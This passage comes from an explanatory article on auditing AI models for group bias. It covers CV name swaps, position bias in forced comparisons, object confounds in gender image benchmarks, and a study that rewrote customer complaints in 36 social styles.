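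Yet when the models scored the CVs for a job, the common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100. As with any proxy, a model may be able to infer an applicant's group without using that information. The test also had limited power to detect discrimination in shortlisting, because every CV met all the mandatory requirements and most models shortlisted everybody.

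Chen and Xiao also showed how an audit can create a false result. When they forced models to choose between two CVs, one comparison gave a selection ratio of 0.39, far below the usual warning level of 0.80. But the models overwhelmingly chose whichever CV came first. When allowed to declare a tie, seven of the nine models did so at least 94% of the time.

The results may differ because Tan and colleagues included languages, the strongest clue to ethnicity. Both studies also measured how often each group received the top score for a job, where a one-point difference can decide who comes top. The models broadly agreed on which groups did best in Tan and colleagues' data, but in Chen and Xiao's the order changed unpredictably from model to model and the margins of error were very wide. Tan and colleagues allowed ties in their one-to-one comparisons, so forced choices can't explain the gaps in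 those comparisons.

### When other content looks like a gender effect

Tests with photographs can have the reverse problem of changing more than the protected feature. Researchers show a model pictures of men and women, ask questions such as "Is this person selfish?" and compare how often it answers "yes". Unlike the texts in a name swap, the pictures may also differ in their objects and backgrounds.

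*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) examined four popular image collections. A program given only a list of the objects in each picture could identify the person's gender 71% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A gender gap measured on these collections could therefore be partly a reaction to objects such as sports equipment or kitchen tools.

The researchers then hid some objects or blurred the background, without changing the person's apparent gender, and measured the gap again. In one collection, slight blurring changed the gap for the model LLaVA-OneVision by 166%. In another, hiding objects moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased model to the second most biased. Changing the lighting, which was only weakly related to gender in most of the collections, usually had little effect.

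These changes show that the scores don't reliably measure the model's reaction to gender itself. They don't show how much of the original gap came from the objects, since blurring a picture could affect the model's answers in other ways. The percentages can also be large because the original gap was small. Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting each bias score along with how much it moves under such changes.

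Whether to control for other content depends on what the auditor wants to know. If women receive worse answers because of the settings in which people photograph them, that is still a gap between groups. The only mistake would be to attribute the whole gap to the model's reaction to their gender.

### A better audit

An auditor can learn more by making several versions of each CV:

| Change to the CV | What a difference in the answer shows |
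|---|---|
| None: run the same text again | Random variation |
| Name only | A reaction to the name and everything it suggests |
| College, address, club or dialect only | A reaction to that cue |
| Name and related cues together | Their combined effect |
| Stronger or weaker qualifications | Whether the model responds to things that should matter |

The auditor needs to measure random variation carefully. Suppose an audit compares average scores for six groups of names. Morla and colleagues calculate that, even if names have no effect, the difference between the highest and lowest of the six scores will be on average about 2.25 times as large as the difference between two runs of the same text. In an earlier draft, they found a ratio of about 2.4 and mistook it for substantial bias.

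Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, used many of these checks in an audit of systems that decide how a company should respond to customers' complaints. Two language models, instructed to preserve every fact, rewrote each of 1,000 real complaints in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. Three systems then decided whether the customer should get money, some other help or nothing.

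Complaints written in styles associated with older, college-educated and richer people did slightly better, but no gap in the share receiving money exceeded half a percentage point. Changing the strength of the facts had at least 49 times as much effect as changing the style, so the small gaps weren't a sign that the systems ignored what they read. But two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Most of the variation that Priest could trace in one system came from incidental wording, not from the social group that the style suggested. An audit that reported only group averages would miss these differences between versions of the same complaint.

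Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. For GPT-4o-mini, this reduced the education gap by 94% and the class gap by 87%. But it reversed two of the gaps in another system, and it didn't clearly make individual decisions more consistent.

Even careful rewriting can change the facts. Two other language models checked a sample of the rewritten complaints and found important changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of them, respectively. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, use an automatic check to discard any CV whose new wording alters the applicant's qualifications. Checking is easier for them because they build their CVs from a known list of qualifications.

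### Which cues should change together

For the invented insurer, customer records show how often members of each group live in the South. An auditor of CVs would need many real CVs from people whose group is known, to estimate how names, colleges, clubs and ways of writing occur together. Without that estimate, the auditor has to judge which other details to change along with the name. If a woman's name becomes a man's, for example, it isn't obvious whether her career break should be removed too. As in Clara's tenure case, the answer depends on which comparator suits the complaint.

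Changing many cues at once can also produce a caricature. Tan and colleagues used stereotypes deliberately, and they say their results measure how models react to prominent cues, not how often real applicants face discrimination.

Another difficulty is that many cues are also qualifications. Membership of a robotics club suggests technical interest as well as gender. Tan and colleagues excluded jobs that required a particular language. When only the stated language differed, the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models tested. They take this as evidence that job relevance can't fully explain the gaps. An employer could reply that Mandarin is useful with customers even if the advertisement doesn't mention it.

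Priest dealt with this by deciding in advance that grammar, vocabulary and politeness should not affect a complaint's outcome, while evidence and the seriousness of the harm should. That works for complaints, but it would not work for hiring an editor, because good grammar is a qualification for the job.

The insurer could use claims records to show that living in the South adds 20 to costs within each group. An employer could similarly check whether people with a given cue do the job better than others in the same group. Employers can measure this only for the people they hired, and their earlier decisions may have depended on the same cues.
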